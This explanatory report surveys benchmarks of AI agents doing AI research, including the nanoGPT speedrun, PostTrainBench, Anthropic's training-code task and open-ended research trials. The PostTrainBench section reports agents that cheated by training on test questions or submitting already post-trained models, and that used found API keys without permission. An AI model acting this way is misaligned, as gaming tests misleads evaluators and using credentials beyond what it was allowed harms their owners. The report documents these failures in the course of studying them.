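We also can't use the 20% figure to compare the agents with an individual person, because many people worked on the contest for a year and its history contains only successful attempts.

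### Agents in the live contest

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In an April note, METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify each record by how deep its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adopting a new library, produced a speedup of about 21-fold, so deeper ideas contributed only another factor of about 1.5.

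However, the contest measures only how much time an idea saves there. One record introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that developers later adopted for the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An agent that found only small improvements could shorten the record by as much as Muon did without producing anything as valuable.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR rated none of them as deep, but they looked much like a random sample of recent human records, so the ratings don't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. METR doesn't know how much the human partners directed the agents, how much computing the agents used, or how many attempts failed. In July, METR (2026) also noted that, for optimisation problems in general,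 agents' contributions are hard to compare with human effort and people mostly report successes.

Agents have since achieved more on a track of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using roughly 14,000 GPU hours. Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

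In Prime Intellect's later experiment, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 3,018 steps. It had no internet access, and its best run lasted three days on eight GPUs, or about 580 GPU hours. Other participants' ideas or a larger budget may therefore explain much of the earlier result.

None of the 153 runs in the later experiment produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and differed more in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one failed run, even if their own bug had caused the failure. Stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the training recipe had changed.

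Prime Intellect had also given the agents a slightly exaggerated estimate of the noise between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. So even a task with a fixed metric tests some research judgement, in this case the ability to interpret noisy results.

### PostTrainBench

The speedrun covers only the initial training of a language model on large amounts of text. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests post-training, the later stage that turns the resulting base model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It has to find its own training data and write its own training code. The four base models and seven targets, which include maths, coding and health advice, give 28 combinations.

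The overall score gives more weight to targets where ordinary post-training brings smaller gains. In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained.

However, the base models scored 18.1% without any training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. This gain is about two thirds as large as the best agent's. Some of the agents' gains may therefore have come from teaching the models the expected answer format.

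In a few cases, a model trained by an agent outscored the developer's own version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where a model has to write correct calls to software tools, while Google's version scored 67%. But the agent trained the model for this one test, whereas Google trained its version for many uses. The 89% is also one of the agent's best results, and its average on function calling across the four base models was 31%.

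Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that its developer had already post-trained. Others found API keys and used them without permission to generate training data. A language model checks every run for forbidden data and substituted models, and a run that fails the check gets the base model's score.

Even without cheating, an agent can overfit to the test to some degree. In a sample run, Claude Opus 4.5 tested its models on 150 of the 164 problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, so the final score almost certainly included problems that had already guided its choices. The effect was probably small in this case, because the agent made only a few such checks and the score rose from 0% to 37%.

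Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Base model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.0 | 47.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School maths | 21.1 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Coding | 6.1 | 29.0 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Health advice | 0.0 | 32.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Creative writing | 0.4 | 37.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
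| Weighted average, all seven targets | 4.5 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. In March, the best agent closed 36% on average across four base models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The developer's version is a single model that does well on all the targets, whereas the agent trained a separate model for each target.

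The harness affects scores here too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. Agents also tend to stop early. Kirgis and colleagues point out that for the leaderboard's GPT-5.5 result, someone told the agent to continue each time it stopped before the ten hours were up.

Researchers are building systems specifically for this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several harnesses that organise the search for data or the training steps, and proposes training models on many similar tasks. This training may make agents better at post-training in general, but it also makes a high score weaker evidence that they can handle an unfamiliar research task.

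### Anthropic's training-code task

In Anthropic's own test, a Claude model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast, and calls the newer result superhuman for this part of research.

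Like any speedup, the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. If someone had already made that code ten times as fast, the same final program would have a speedup of 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges this and warns against reading the figure as a speedup of real training. According to Prime Intellect, the test runs on ordinary processors rather than the GPUs that companies use to train large models.

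Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative, since they all start from the same code. The rise from 3 to 52 is too large for the starting point alone to explain. But a speedup of 52 doesn't make the model 13 times as good as a person who reached 4, because the person could have continued. A speedup of 52 is almost three fourfold speedups in a row (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). If each took a person as long as the first, reaching 52 would take about 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because later savings are usually harder to find.

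Anthropic measured all of this itself. It doesn't report an outside check of the speedups or the human estimate, and it doesn't say how many people the estimate is based on. An outside check would help because a faulty correctness test can lead to a huge false speedup, as happened with GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel. To rule this out, outsiders would need the starting code, the final programs and the correctness tests.

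### Two readings of the rising scores

Anthropic treats such results as early signs that AI can automate research. It argues that breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic says agents already do this well, so each researcher could direct far more work than before, even if agents never learn to choose good questions. The speedrun's history gives this view some support, because shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the gain.

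Kirgis and colleagues object that a fixed metric leaves out much of what makes research difficult. Before the loop starts, someone has chosen the question, decided what counts as an answer and built a test that quickly shows whether a change helped. In open-ended research, agents have to choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognise when to start again. They can't learn this just by trying to raise a score.

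The two sides classify one experiment differently. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

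Anthropic calls this the first demonstration of Claude carrying out an open-ended research project from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the tasks with an automatic score. The agents designed every experiment, which goes well beyond tuning a kernel, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses in its products, perhaps because the agents had partly fitted their methods to the test.

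Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement directly. It asked Claude models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So newer models give better advice when a researcher has made a mistake, but the test doesn't show that they choose better overall. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals.

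### Two open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested the missing part by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits that can be controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

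Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs and full web access. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the model did all the engineering for the research.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents soon dropped these hypotheses after small experiments, often on data they had made up or picked by hand. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist.

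The agents also responded poorly to criticism. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer to grade its draft, and in 15 rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, although they had enough time and money left to do so. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

A further run on the second question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, had most of the same problems. The agent did find and use a dataset in which the new data really differed from the old, while the earlier runs had relied almost entirely on artificial differences. It also used up its budget in just over two days, so spending too little can't fully explain these problems.

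Both papers scored well below the borderline, and the reviewers were confident. Rejection alone would be weak evidence, because conference reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. The reviewers of these two papers may have been stricter because they knew that an AI had written them and because they had spent months on their own approaches.

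The experiment had no human control, and the original authors had far more than six days, so the result doesn't show that a skilled researcher with the same time and budget would have done better. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also note that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and that this may have influenced the design and interpretation.

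Two questions and two models are too few to judge agents in general. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. A stronger model might avoid some of the failures, especially since dropping ideas after one weak experiment also separated weak models from strong ones in the speedrun.

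Open-ended research might also become more like a loop of scoring and revision if AI reviewers can judge it reliably. The AI reviews of the two papers identified many of the same faults as the human experts, so an agent could in principle use such reviews as its score. However, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and a useful reviewer must also recognise good papers. Repeatedly selecting papers by their review scores could also favour those that only appeal to the reviewer. One of the outside AI reviewers had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

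### From faster tasks to faster research

A faster kernel does little for a program that spends most of its time elsewhere, and the same is true of one faster task within research as a whole. If agents make a share a of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also applies to its own work. If agents did half of the work 52 times as fast, the overall speedup would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/52) ≈ 1.96. If they did 90% of it that fast, the overall speedup would be about 8.5. The share of the work that agents can do therefore matters more than how fast they do it, and none of these loops measures that share.

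In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. In June, it had reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that 130 research staff gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic had already said that the code figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity and that the true effect was probably somewhat less than the staff estimate.

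The September finding is strong evidence that a 52-fold speedup on one task, or eight times as much code, doesn't mean research has sped up by the same factor. It doesn't rule out a smaller speedup. Both the finding and the two figures come from Anthropic's own measurements.

It also doesn't settle the dispute over research judgement. Poor judgement in agents would hold back the overall pace, but so would slow training runs or a shortage of people to review code, which Anthropic names as a new bottleneck. If these other bottlenecks are the main cause, the pace could rise once companies remove them, even if agents remain poor at choosing questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work on the most advanced models depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined metrics.
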